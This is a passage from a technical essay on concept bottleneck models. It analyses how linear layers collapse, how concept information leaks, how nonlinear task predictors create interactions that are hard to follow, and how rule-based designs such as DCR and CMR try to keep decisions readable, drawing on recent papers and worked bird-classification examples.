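The Label-free CBM has a more basic weakness, which it shares with many recent CBMs built on vision-language models. An image becomes a list of *d* activations, *a*. The concept encoder multiplies them by a matrix *W_c* to get *k* concept scores, and the task predictor multiplies the scores by a second matrix, *W_f*. The totals for the classes are

*W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c) a*.

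The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the raw activations. The concepts matter only if they restrict which linear classifier the model can be.

If *W_c* has full column rank, they do not. Full column rank means that no column of *W_c* is a combination of the others, which requires at least as many concepts as activations. In that case *W_c* has a left inverse,

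*W_c⁺ = (W_cᵀ W_c)⁻¹ W_cᵀ*, with *W_c⁺ W_c = I*.

For any linear classifier *W* on the raw activations, setting *W_f = W W_c⁺* gives *W_f W_c = W W_c⁺ W_c = W*. A task predictor can therefore reproduce any linear classifier exactly, whatever the concepts are.

An example with two activations shows how this works. Suppose the best classifier for some class computes 3*a*₁ − *a*₂. The model has two meaningless concepts, "yeoxs", with the score *a*₁ + *a*₂, and "dacbud", with the score *a*₁ − *a*₂. A task predictor that gives "yeoxs" a weight of 1 and "dacbud" a weight of 2 computes

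1(*a*₁ + *a*₂) + 2(*a*₁ − *a*₂) = 3*a*₁ − *a*₂.

The accuracy is unchanged, and the model can now display an explanation in which "dacbud" counted twice as much as "yeoxs".

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran this experiment on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They replaced the concepts with random strings of letters in one run, and with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio", in another. Linear CBMs still classified more than 85% of the images correctly. A linear classifier on the activations, without concepts, reached 91.3%.

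The experiment shows that the accuracy of a linear CBM is no evidence that its concepts are relevant. Tapli and colleagues go further and conclude that such models bypass their concepts entirely, but the algebra does not show this. Any two linear layers multiply into one, even when every concept score is accurate and the decision follows from the scores. When there are fewer concepts than activations, the concepts also restrict the classifier, though they may still leave it enough freedom to be accurate. A developer who reports 85% accuracy with sensible concepts should also report the accuracy with the same number of nonsense concepts, and Tapli and colleagues want this comparison to become standard practice.

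They also propose a check on the concept list before any training. A vision-language model scores every concept for every image, and the check computes the entropy of the scores. Lower entropy is better, on the assumption that a relevant list produces a few high scores per image and an irrelevant one spreads them evenly. With a vision-language model called SAIL, the check separated the lists clearly. For photographs of places, the relevant concepts scored 3.08 and the Roman-law terms 4.51. With CLIP, it failed on the birds, where the Roman-law terms scored slightly better (4.42) than CUB's own attributes (4.46).

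### Whether a nonlinearity repairs the collapse

Tapli and colleagues address this by making the concept encoder nonlinear. In their abstract, they describe the new layer as sitting between the concept scores and the classifier, but in the method it is inside the encoder, and the task predictor remains linear. The encoder first computes hidden values *h* = ReLU(*W*₁*a*), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and then computes the concept scores as *W*₂*h*. Because of the ReLU, the matrices no longer multiply into a single matrix acting on *a*.

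With this change, the choice of concepts affected accuracy. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered the nonlinear model's accuracy on ImageNet100 from about 85% to roughly 60%, but made almost no difference to the linear model. The nonlinear model's accuracy with random strings was still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

The algebra may explain why so much accuracy survives. The last two steps of the repaired model are still linear and multiply into one matrix, *W_f W*₂, which acts on *h*, so the repair has moved the collapse up by one layer. If *W*₂ has full column rank, the task predictor can reproduce any linear classifier on *h*. The hidden values depend on the concept list because the encoder learned them while fitting the concept scores, which would explain why nonsense concepts now reduce accuracy somewhat. But the ReLU need not destroy much information. For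 example, if one hidden value is ReLU(*v*) and another is ReLU(−*v*), subtracting the second from the first gives back *v*.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that a nonlinearity is enough. They consider concept scores with no meaning at all, *s* = σ(*Pa*), where *P* is a matrix of random numbers and σ is a nonlinear function that can be undone, such as tanh. The activations of a trained network usually vary in far fewer directions than there are activations. Suppose they vary in only *m* directions, so that *a* = *Uz* for a fixed matrix *U* and a list *z* of *m* numbers. A task predictor can then recover the activations in three steps:

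1. Undo the nonlinearity, which gives σ⁻¹(*s*) = *PUz*.
2. Multiply by the left inverse of *PU*, which gives *z*. The inverse almost certainly exists if there are at least *m* random concepts.
3. Multiply by *U*, which gives *a*, and apply the original network's classifier.

The result is the original network's decision, reached through meaningless concepts. This takes only *m* concepts, not *d*, so even a list much shorter than the number of activations may preserve all the information in them. If the activations lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one, the number of random concepts needed still grows mainly with the number of directions in which the activations vary, but the task predictor has to be flexible enough to learn to recover the activations from the concepts.

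The proof shows only that such a task predictor exists, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested whether training would find one, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. CBMs with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than CBMs with the same number of random concepts.

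Tapli and colleagues' model doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, because a ReLU cannot be undone value by value and their task predictor is linear. But the proof shows that nonlinearity alone doesn't prevent reconstruction, and a more flexible task predictor would make reconstruction easier. The nonlinear encoder seems to make accuracy somewhat more informative about the concept list, but it doesn't ensure that the decision depends only on the concepts.

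Another part of Tapli and colleagues' method may work against the repair. The nonlinear encoder lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3%, so they trained the task predictor to imitate a linear classifier that uses all the raw activations. This raised accuracy to 85.6%, but it also rewards the task predictor for extracting whatever information from the raw activations it can get through the concept scores. They acknowledge that these models still need testing for leakage.

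### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that in most real applications a useful model needs some leakage, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every property a task will require. A model with no concept for scales, for example, will fail to recognise reptiles if its decision can use only the listed concepts. In the notation above, the image *X* contains information about the answer *Y* that the true concepts *C* lack, so I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is greater than zero, and only leakage can bring that information to the task predictor.

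Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and compared two models. One was an independently trained CBM, which has very little leakage. The other was a hybrid CBM, which passes 500 unlabelled numbers to the task predictor alongside the 22 concept scores. The hybrid was also trained with an extra penalty, the task loss computed after replacing all 22 scores with their true values.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with the penalty |
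|---|---|---|
| Numbers reaching the task predictor | 22 | 522 |
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Area under the ROC curve for concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Top five weights per species shared with an independent CBM | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The hybrid was far more accurate at the task and about equally accurate on the concepts. Correcting its concepts improved its predictions further. The last row compares the five largest weights for each species. The hybrid shared 4.31 of them with the independent CBM, almost as many as two independent CBMs shared when they differed only in their random starting points. Its largest weights were mostly on the same named concepts, even though it also had 500 unlabelled numbers as inputs. A hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.01.

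The penalty works because it trains the task predictor on true concepts plus whatever else the representation contains, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls the residual, *R*. The lowest loss that the predictor can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the answer:

H(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = H(*Y* | *C*) − I(*Y*; *R* | *C*).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the model can lower the loss only by filling the residual with information that the concepts lack. Storing a second copy of the concepts there does not lower the loss, since the true values are already available.

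The penalty also addresses the common complaint that leakage makes interventions less effective. When the concept list was incomplete, several leaky models hardly responded to corrections, but all of them responded once Espinosa Zarlenga added the penalty. Even an ordinary network with no separate loss for predicting the concepts became correctable when the penalty set 22 of its neurons to the true concept values during training. Those neurons came to track the concepts with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81.

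The effect of a correction also depends on where the leaked information is stored. In the example of the striped chests, it is in the score itself, so a correction overwrites it. In a hybrid CBM or a CEM, a correction changes the concept but leaves the rest of the information in place. Espinosa Zarlenga's results on animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts show the difference. Jointly trained CBMs, which can store leaked information only in their scores, became more accurate than independent ones with the penalty, but their accuracy initially dropped when someone corrected the concepts.

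Even when the concept list is incomplete, a leaky model gives up a complete account of its decisions. The 22 scores of a CBM without leakage cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they fully determine the model's decision, including its mistakes. The hybrid is about 26 points more accurate, but its 22 scores do not determine its decision, because two birds with identical scores can receive different answers. The defence is therefore weaker where Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the leaky model gives up nothing, because a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. This argument confuses explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's decision.

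Comparing the weights also does not show how much of the decision the named concepts account for. The five largest weights may all belong to named concepts while 500 small ones add up to more. The overlap indicates only that the hybrid uses the named concepts in much the same way as the independent CBM does.

### Telling benign leakage from harmful leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the residual to contain all the information about the answer that the concepts lack:

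I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*).

*Localization* requires that all the information a concept contributes to the answer be in the part of the representation that a correction changes. If information about stripes were also in the residual, a birdwatcher who set "striped chest" to 0 would leave the model with contradictory evidence. Leakage that violates this condition makes corrections unreliable. The condition is hard to test directly because it involves mutual information between long vectors, and because nobody knows which part of a vector in a CEM is the residual.

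The simplest way for an auditor to test the consequences of leakage is to replace more and more predicted concept values with the true ones and watch the accuracy. If accuracy falls, the task predictor relied on information that the corrections removed. If it rises, the corrections work, but leakage may still be present, as the hybrid CBM illustrates. Parisini and colleagues call poor performance under intervention a sure sign of leakage and good performance weak evidence of its absence.

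An auditor can also measure how much of the decision the explanation leaves out. In a hybrid CBM with a linear task predictor, the auditor can add up the contributions of all the unlabelled numbers and show the sum on its own line, next to "striped chest" and "white throat". If that sum is usually small, the named concepts explain most of the decision. If it often reverses the answer, a list of concept scores is misleading even if each score is accurate. This sum can't be separated out in a CEM, because its vectors mix the concept with everything else. The auditor can still look for pairs of images with nearly identical scores and different decisions, which show that something other than the scores caused the difference.

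Neither of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions depends on what the leaked information is about. Suppose the concept list omits leg colour, and one species usually appears in front of reeds. The residual could carry leg colour, which a birdwatcher would also want on the list, or the reeds, which reflect where people happened to take the photographs. Both predict the species in the data, so sufficiency requires both. A model can therefore have benign leakage in the formal sense and still rely on the background.

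Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may encourage such shortcuts and can severely weaken interventions when the images change. He replies that shortcuts affect neural networks in general and that research on concept-based models should treat them separately. This is a reasonable way to divide research, but it does not help someone who has to judge an explanation. Concepts are named partly so that a person can notice when a model relies on the wrong thing, and a person reading the named concepts cannot see a shortcut in the residual.

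Finding a shortcut requires images in which it no longer works, such as photographs of the same bird species away from the reeds. The auditor compares the leaky model with an independently trained CBM on both usual and unusual photographs. If the leaky model keeps its advantage on the unusual photographs, the residual probably contains information about the bird. If the advantage disappears, much of the extra accuracy came from the background, and it is better to add the missing concepts to the list than to rely on leakage.

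## When the step from concepts to decision is too complex to follow

Even when the concept scores are accurate, leak no extra information, and completely determine the decision, a reader still has to work out how they determine it. This takes only multiplication and addition if the task predictor is linear. But if it is a neural network, the effect of each concept may depend on all the others, so someone who knows every score may still be unable to predict the decision.

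Most concept-based models use a linear predictor. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) names only a few exceptions, including concept embedding models. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* defines a concept bottleneck model as having a linear predictor, while *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) allows the predictor to be either a linear layer or a neural network.

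### A fixed amount for each concept

A linear predictor computes the total for a class as

*w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k + b*,

where the *c*'s are the concept scores, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the bias. Changing "striped chest" from 0 to 1 changes the total by *w₁*, whatever the rest of the bird looks like. A reader who knows this weight knows what stripes do to the total for every bird.

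The effect on the probability does vary. In the first striped-chest example, subtracting 1.8 from a total of 1.1 lowers the probability of species A from 0.75 to 0.33. Subtracting 1.8 from a total of 5 lowers it only from 0.993 to 0.961. But the direction of the effect never changes, so stripes cannot count for species A in one bird and against it in another.

In a nonlinear predictor, the effect of one concept can depend on another. Suppose males of species A have a striped chest and a dark throat, and females have a plain chest and a white throat. Birds with a striped chest and a white throat, or a plain chest and a dark throat, belong to species B.

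| Striped chest | White throat | Species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 0 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 1 | B |

The rule for species A is "exactly one of the two", and no linear predictor can reproduce it. If a positive total means species A and any other total means species B, the four rows require

*w₁ + b* > 0,

*w₂ + b* > 0,

*b* ≤ 0,

*w₁ + w₂ + b* ≤ 0.

Adding the two conditions for species A gives *w₁ + w₂ + 2b* > 0, while adding the two for species B gives *w₁ + w₂ + 2b* ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights and bias satisfy all four conditions. Moving the cut-off away from zero doesn't help, because that is the same as changing the bias. A linear predictor can therefore get at most three of the four kinds of bird right.

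Replacing each weight with a curve doesn't help either. Neural additive models, another of the exceptions in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, pass each concept through its own small network and then add up the results. The contribution of the stripes no longer has to be proportional to their score, but it still cannot depend on the throat, so the same two sums lead to the same contradiction. The rule needs an interaction, which is a term that involves both concepts at once:

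*c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂*.

This equals 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. Adding stripes changes it by 1 − 2*c₂, which is +1 for a bird with a dark throat and −1 for a bird with a white one.

### What importance lists and single interventions leave out

Many explanations rank concepts by their average effect on the decision. If the four combinations of stripes and white throat are equally likely, adding stripes has an effect of +1 on half of the birds and −1 on the other half, so the average effect is zero. The average effect of the white throat is also zero, so both concepts would be ranked as having no effect even though together they determine the species. The pair has one bit of mutual information with the species, while each concept alone has none.

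With other proportions, the list misleads in a different way. If 80% of birds have dark throats, whether or not their chests are striped, the average effect of stripes is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A reader would conclude that stripes are evidence for species A, which is wrong for one bird in five. Ignoring the signs stops the effects from cancelling, so both concepts rank highly. But they would rank just as highly if the two species were swapped, so a reader still couldn't learn from the list how to use them.

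Intervening on a single concept shows more, but only about the bird being tested. Removing the stripes from a male of species A changes the answer to B, but removing them from a bird with both features changes the answer from B to A. A birdwatcher who tries only the male will think that stripes always favour species A. Single interventions can also miss concepts that matter. Suppose a model predicts an illness if a patient has a fever or a rash, and this patient has both. Setting only one of these concepts to 0 leaves the prediction unchanged, while setting both to 0 changes it.

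An auditor can measure an interaction by changing two concepts together. The auditor keeps all other scores for an image fixed, sets the pair to each of its four combinations, and computes

*f*(1, 1) − *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 1) + *f*(0, 0),

where *f* is the model's total. The result is always zero for a linear predictor, and −2 for the "exactly one" formula. The auditor should use totals and not probabilities, because the logistic function can make concepts in a linear model appear to interact. With 112 concepts there are 6,216 pairs to test, which takes a computer little time, and a person needs to look only at the pairs with large values.

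A large interaction found by this check may have no practical importance, because some combinations of concepts never occur in real images. An interaction can also depend on a third concept. If the rule is "an odd number of these three concepts is present", the interaction between any two is −2 when the third is absent and +2 when it is present. These average to zero over equally likely combinations, so the auditor should average the absolute values of the interactions.

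### How much a reader has to keep track of

With *k* yes-or-no concepts, a linear predictor has *k* weights and a bias for each class. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible interactions between pairs, and 2^*k* possible combinations of concepts.

| Concepts | Weights and bias | Pairwise interactions | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 15 | 64 |
| 32 | 33 | 496 | about 4.3 billion |
| 112 | 113 | 6,216 | about 5 × 10³³ |

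Someone who checked one combination of concepts per second would finish in about a minute with 6 concepts and in 136 years with 32. Soft scores make checking even harder, because a neural network may treat a score of 0.6 quite differently from a score of 1.

The number of combinations is a worst case, which applies when the model's answers for some combinations don't help predict its answers for the others. Almost any structure in the decision rule reduces it. If the decision depends on only two of the 112 concepts, a table with four rows describes it completely. A rule such as "at least three of these five symptoms" covers 32 combinations and is linear, with a weight of 1 for each symptom and a bias of −2.5. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) gives "three out of five symptoms" as an example of a rule that linear predictors cannot handle, which is true only if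 the rule means exactly three.

Breaking a rule into steps can also make it easier to follow. To find out whether an odd number of 112 concepts are present, a reader can go down the list and remember only whether the count so far is odd. Each of the 111 steps combines two yes-or-no values, so every step has the same four cases. This works because "odd so far" means something to the reader. A neural network also computes its answer in steps, but its intermediate results usually don't mean anything to the reader.

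Experiments in psychology support the idea that people find short rules easier. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) showed people drawings of "amoebas" that differed in features such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Participants briefly saw which amoebas belonged to a species and which did not, then classified them from memory. Across 41 types of rule, they made more mistakes when the rule's shortest logical formula was longer. A rule about a single feature has length 1, a rule that requires both of two features has length 2, and a rule that requires exactly one of the two has length 4. A rule that depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even already has length 10 with three features.

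Formula length and whether the species was the smaller or the larger group of amoebas together explained about half of the variation in performance. This is indirect evidence about explanations, because participants had to discover the rule from examples. Someone who reads the rule in words may find "an odd number of these" much easier to understand than the length of its formula suggests.

People also seem able to consider only a few interacting variables at once. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), participants interpreted graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Based on this kind of evidence, *An alternative to the black box* limited the decision trees in its scheduling method to three variables after the first. It also preferred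 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a job is delayed, to questions about how long the delay is.

That may be stricter than necessary, because the experiment tested variables that people had to consider together, whereas a reader can follow a decision tree one question at a time. For the same reason, the limit does not apply directly to linear predictors. A sum with 112 terms is tedious, but a reader can add them one by one and remember only the running total.

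### What linearity costs in accuracy

A linear predictor avoids interactions, but it loses accuracy when the right answer depends on them. Turan and colleagues showed this with 5,000 computer-generated scenes, each with one to four shapes that were square or round and orange or blue. They gave the predictors perfect information about every shape. When the task was to recognise scenes with an orange square or a blue circle, a linear layer was right 76.6% of the time and a network with 16 hidden units was right 95.3% of the time. When the task was to recognise scenes with exactly one blue shape, the linear layer was right 67.7% of the time and the network 98.2%.

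The linear layer may have learned nothing about the task, despite its 76.6% accuracy. For a single shape, "orange square or blue circle" is the same kind of rule as the one for the birds, because neither colour nor form is informative alone. If all numbers and kinds of shape were equally likely, about 76.6% of the scenes would contain at least one of the two objects, so a layer that always answered "yes" would do just as well.

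Turan and colleagues also compared linear and nonlinear predictors on larger datasets, using the same concept representation for both.

| Dataset | Linear | Nonlinear | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOLogic | 58.8% | 70.1% | 11.3 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 89.1% | 97.8% | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 79.3% | 3.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 95.4% | 98.1% | 2.7 |
| ImageNet | 68.6% | 69.0% | 0.4 |

The two largest differences are on COCOLogic and CLEVR-Hans7, whose classes combine several concepts. COCOLogic defines its classes by logical rules about what a photograph contains. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes of computer-drawn scenes, defined by combinations of objects such as a small cube with a small metal sphere. In CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the class is usually the main object in the image. The COCOLogic figures appear to be balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

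Part of the difference on the CLEVR scenes may come from how the predictors handle the order of objects in the input, rather than from interactions. The nonlinear predictor was apparently a Set Transformer, a network that ignores that order. A linear layer has to learn separate weights for each position in the list, which puts it at a disadvantage even when the rule is simple.

The tiny difference on ImageNet doesn't prove that the task suits linear predictors in general either. The concepts came from a list of 10,000 common phrases in image captions, which includes class names such as "candle" and "crate". A predictor doesn't need interactions between concepts if one of them is almost the same as the class it has to predict.

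Developers can exploit this deliberately by making "exactly one blue shape" itself a concept, which lets a linear predictor solve the counting task with a single weight. Turan and colleagues object that such concepts are harder to detect, harder to interpret as they become more specific, and useless for other tasks. Such concepts also move the complexity into the concept encoder, where someone reading the predictor's weights cannot see it.

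The concept scores in this comparison were fixed. When developers train the concept predictor and the decision layer together, restricting the decision layer to a linear function can cause leakage instead of lowering accuracy. An auditor should therefore check for leakage if a jointly trained linear CBM matches a nonlinear one on a task that clearly involves interactions between concepts.

The evidence is mixed on whether nonlinear predictors rely more than linear ones on misleading patterns in the data. Turan and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor on scenes with such patterns, such as grey cubes that were typical of one class, and tested them on scenes without the patterns. On CLEVR-Hans7, accuracy fell by 7.4 points for the nonlinear predictor and 5.1 for the linear one. On CLEVR-Hans3, it fell by 3.7 and 5.1 points, respectively. Even so, a misleading combination of concepts is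 harder to notice in an explanation, because "grey" and "cube" may each look harmless.

### When a linear predictor is also hard to follow

A linear predictor that maps 10,000 concepts to ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 10 million weights. Even a short extract can be confusing. For the class "candle", the five concepts that Turan and colleagues' linear CBM selected most often were "candle", "candles", "soothing", "birthday" and "wei".

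Near-duplicates such as "candle" and "candles" make individual weights almost meaningless. If both concepts always have the same score *c*, together they contribute (*w₁ + w₂*)*c*, so only the sum of the weights matters. Weights of 1 and 2, 3 and 0, or 103 and −100 all lead to the same decision for every image. Yet a reader would conclude from 3 and 0 that "candles" is irrelevant, and from 103 and −100 that it is strong evidence against a candle. Developers can penalise large weights during training, which rules out the extreme pair but leaves a somewhat arbitrary choice among the others.

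The choice of weights matters when someone changes one concept without the other. Changing "candles" from 1 to 0 while leaving "candle" at 1 lowers the total by 2 with the first pair of weights and raises it by 100 with the last. Concepts on real lists are rarely exact duplicates, but the closer two concepts are to being duplicates, the less the data determine their separate weights.

A concept's contribution also depends on the baseline used to measure it. In the first example, the white throat had a score of 0.2 and a weight of −1, so it seemed to count slightly against species A. Now suppose the average bird scores 0.5 on both concepts, and the explanation measures each score from this average.

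| | Contribution measured from 0 | Contribution measured from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| White throat | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bias | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The model and its decision are the same, but the throat now counts in favour of species A because it is less white than average. Both columns are correct. One compares the bird with an imaginary bird that has neither feature, and the other compares it with an average bird. The difference matters when a predictor has hundreds of negative weights for concepts that are usually absent. Those absent concepts contribute nothing and disappear from the explanation when contributions are measured from zero, but they may take up most of it when contributions are measured from the average.

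With several classes, a concept's weight for one class also means little without its weights for the others. If "striped chest" has a weight of 2 for species A and 3 for species B, stripes raise both totals but favour B over A. Adding the same number to the stripe weights of all 200 species would leave every decision unchanged. An explanation of why the model chose A over B should therefore show the differences between their weights.

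Using fewer concepts makes the step from concepts to decision easier to follow. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that starts with an opaque model and a large pool of concepts. It repeatedly looks for the inputs on which a compact model differs most from the opaque one, and adds concepts that cover what is missing there. It also orders the concepts so that the model can decide easy cases from only the first few. A short list of weights is easier to read, but readable weights guarantee little on their own, as the nonsense concepts that Tapli and colleagues tested illustrate.

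The number and meaning of the concepts can matter more than whether the predictor is linear. A table of 64 rows completely describes any rule over six yes-or-no concepts, however nonlinear. That table may well be easier to check than the 22,400 weights of Koh and colleagues' linear bird model.

### Whether a user could reach the same decision

The definition of interpretability by Barbiero and colleagues, under which the user must reach the model's results independently, covers both kinds of predictor. They call this condition inference equivariance. If *m* is the model's function, *h* is the user's own reasoning and τ translates the model's symbols into the user's words, it requires that, for every input *c*,

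τ(*m*(*c*)) = *h*(τ(*c*)).

For the "exactly one" rule, the model might turn the input (1, 0) into the output 1, which translates as "species A". The user can instead translate (1, 0) as "striped chest, no white throat" and work out the species without the model. If both routes always end at the same species, the definition is satisfied.

Barbiero and colleagues call a model partially interpretable if the two routes agree only for some inputs. Partial agreement can hide a serious misunderstanding. Suppose 49% of birds have only the stripes, 49% have neither feature, 1% have both and 1% have only the white throat. A user who believes that stripes simply mean species A will predict the model's output correctly for 98% of birds. An auditor has to test the rare combinations to discover the mistake.

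An auditor cannot test every possible image, since even a black-and-white picture of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore prove a theorem about when an auditor can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(*D*) steps, where *D* is the number of input features, such as pixels. The concepts must contain everything in the input that matters for the answer, and there must be fewer concepts than input features. The translation must also be sound, meaning that each concept's name applies to the same things for the model and for the user.

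If these conditions hold, the auditor can ignore the pixels and check only the combinations of concepts. With *K* yes-or-no concepts there are at most 2^*K* combinations, and 2^*K* < exp(*K*) < exp(*D*). This can reduce the number of checks enormously, but the number still doubles with every added concept. There are about 4,000 times as many combinations of the 112 bird concepts as there are possible versions of the small black-and-white picture.

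The theorem also states that the conditions are necessary, but the proof of this half treats the model as a table of unrelated rows. An auditor who knows more about the model may need far fewer checks. Suppose the model and the user each apply a linear formula, and the auditor can see their totals. If the totals agree when all concepts are absent and when each concept is present alone, the two formulas must have the same bias and weights. For 112 concepts, that takes 113 checks. The same argument applies to a linear formula over pixels, which involves no concepts.

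To shrink the table, Barbiero and colleagues recommend task predictors in which each step uses few concepts and complicated functions are built from simpler ones. They also ask for "functional transparency", which means that the user understands the model's parameters as well as its inputs and could predict the result of changing them. In the first example, a user could predict that doubling the stripe weight from 2 to 4 would add 1.8 to the bird's total, but nobody could predict the effect of doubling one of the roughly 3,000 weights in the knee model this way.

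A later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), applies the definition to the "exactly one" rule. In its example, a student can reason only in linear terms, while a researcher can also use a term that switches on when both concepts are present. Only the researcher can simulate the model, so it is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. The paper concludes that a model is interpretable only if the user can both predict its outputs and reason about its structure. Neural task predictors fail this standard because their behaviour is arbitrary, while linear ones are often too weak for the task. Designs that use short logical rules, or that give a nonlinear predictor only a few selected concepts, are meant to avoid both problems.

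Applying this standard requires knowing what kinds of structure a particular user can reason about, which the paper takes as given. A radiologist might easily follow the rule "exactly one of these two signs is present" but be unable to follow a sum of a hundred weights, even though the sum is the simpler function mathematically.

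## Ways to keep a nonlinear decision readable

No linear predictor can reproduce the "exactly one of the two" rule, but the rule splits into two cases. A male of species A has a striped chest and no white throat, and a female has a white throat and no striped chest. Someone looking at a single bird needs only one of these short lists of conditions. Several designs build on this idea by having a neural network write or pick a short rule for each input, which the model then applies to the concept scores. The reader can check the rule but cannot see why the network chose it.

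### Writing a rule for each input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR). It builds on a concept embedding model, so every concept has both a score and a vector. For each class, two small neural networks take the concepts' vectors as input. One determines whether a concept is relevant, and the other determines whether the rule should require it to be present or absent. The model joins the relevant conditions with "and" to form the rule, then evaluates the rule on the scores alone. For a soft, yellow fruit that is not round, the rule for "banana" might be "yellow and not round", with softness left out as irrelevant.

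When a condition requires a concept to be absent, its value is 1 minus the concept's score. The value of the whole rule is the lowest value among its conditions. A bird that scores 0.9 for "striped chest" and 0.2 for "white throat" therefore satisfies "striped chest and no white throat" to the degree min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8.

The networks' outputs are also numbers between 0 and 1, which the displayed rule rounds. A condition with relevance *r* and value *v* enters the calculation as max(1 − *r*, *v*). Suppose a third concept has a relevance of 0.4 and its condition has a value of 0.1. The displayed rule omits this concept, but the calculation includes it as max(0.6, 0.1) = 0.6, which lowers the result from 0.8 to 0.6. An omitted concept cannot lower the result below 0.5, because a relevance under 0.5 always gives a number above 0.5. This may be why the rounded rules that Barbiero and colleagues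 list gave a different label from the unrounded ones in at most 0.02% of cases. The agreement mostly follows from the arithmetic, so it is little evidence that the networks produce sensible rules.

Tasks with known rules provide better evidence. DCR recovered all four cases of the "exactly one" rule. It also learned to add two handwritten digits without concept labels, including the rule that the sum is 17 when one digit is 9 and the other is 8. Its accuracy on this task was 97.4%, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for systems given the rules of addition in advance.

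But the choice of rule can also encode the answer. For the two species with striped chests, suppose the vector for "striped chest" also contains information about the beak. When the bird belongs to species A, the network can write "striped chest" as the rule for species A, which is true of the bird. When the bird belongs to species B, the network can write "no striped chest" as the rule for species A, which is false. The model classifies both birds correctly and follows its rules exactly, but its decision depends on the beak.

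DCR's results suggest that some of its accuracy comes from information in the vectors that its rules do not show. Its advantage over models that use only the scores was largest, up to about 25% in the area under the ROC curve, on tasks where the vectors held more information than the scores. In a test on celebrity faces where some concepts differed between training and testing, the models that used only scores did little better than chance, while DCR still performed well. Barbiero and colleagues attribute this to the additional information in the vectors.

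Each rule also explains the model's decision on only one input. A reader who has seen the rule for a male of species A might wrongly conclude that a bird with a plain chest and a white throat is not species A. The model would produce a different rule for that bird and classify it correctly. To describe the model as a whole, Barbiero and colleagues use "or" to join all the rules it produces for the training data. They acknowledge that the result is an approximation that may not match the model's exact reasoning.

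### Choosing from a fixed rulebook

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) presents concept-based memory reasoning (CMR), a model whose rules people can read before they use it. During training, CMR learns a fixed set of rules, each of which marks every concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. For a new image, a neural network called the selector chooses a rule based on the image itself, and the model applies that rule to the concept scores.

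A fixed rulebook makes some guarantees possible. Suppose the rulebook for species A contains only the rule for males and the rule for females. Neither rule holds for a bird with both a striped chest and a white throat, so the model can never assign such a bird to species A, whichever rule the selector picks. For larger rulebooks, software can check such properties automatically. Debot and colleagues give the example of never predicting "apple" when the concept "blue" is active. The guarantee applies to the concept scores, so if the concept encoder misses the white throat, the model may still choose species A.

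The guarantee also covers only positive predictions. If the model predicts "species A", the selected rule holds, but if it predicts "not species A", the selected rule fails and another rule in the book may still hold. For example, the selector can reject a male of species A by picking the rule for females. An auditor can count how often a rejected input satisfies another rule in the book. If this happens often, the selector is making many of the decisions itself.

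Debot and colleagues prove that, in an extreme case, the selector can make all of CMR's decisions. It needs only three rules: one that always holds, one that requires every concept to be present and one that requires every concept to be absent. The selector picks the first rule when the answer should be yes, and whichever of the other two fails when it should be no. The proof shows that CMR can match the accuracy of any neural network, whatever concepts it uses, but they acknowledge that the choice of rule would then be just a proxy for the answer.

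To discourage this, CMR's training favors rules that resemble the concept scores of the inputs they apply to. For example, a good rule for male birds of species A should describe a typical male. This preference applies only when the correct answer is yes, so the selector can still reject a bird by picking a rule that does not fit it.

Experts can also add their own rules to the rulebook or keep a concept out of every rule, which Debot and colleagues suggest as a way to remove biases. But the selector still receives the whole image as input, so it could choose one rule for men and another for women even after gender is removed from every rule.

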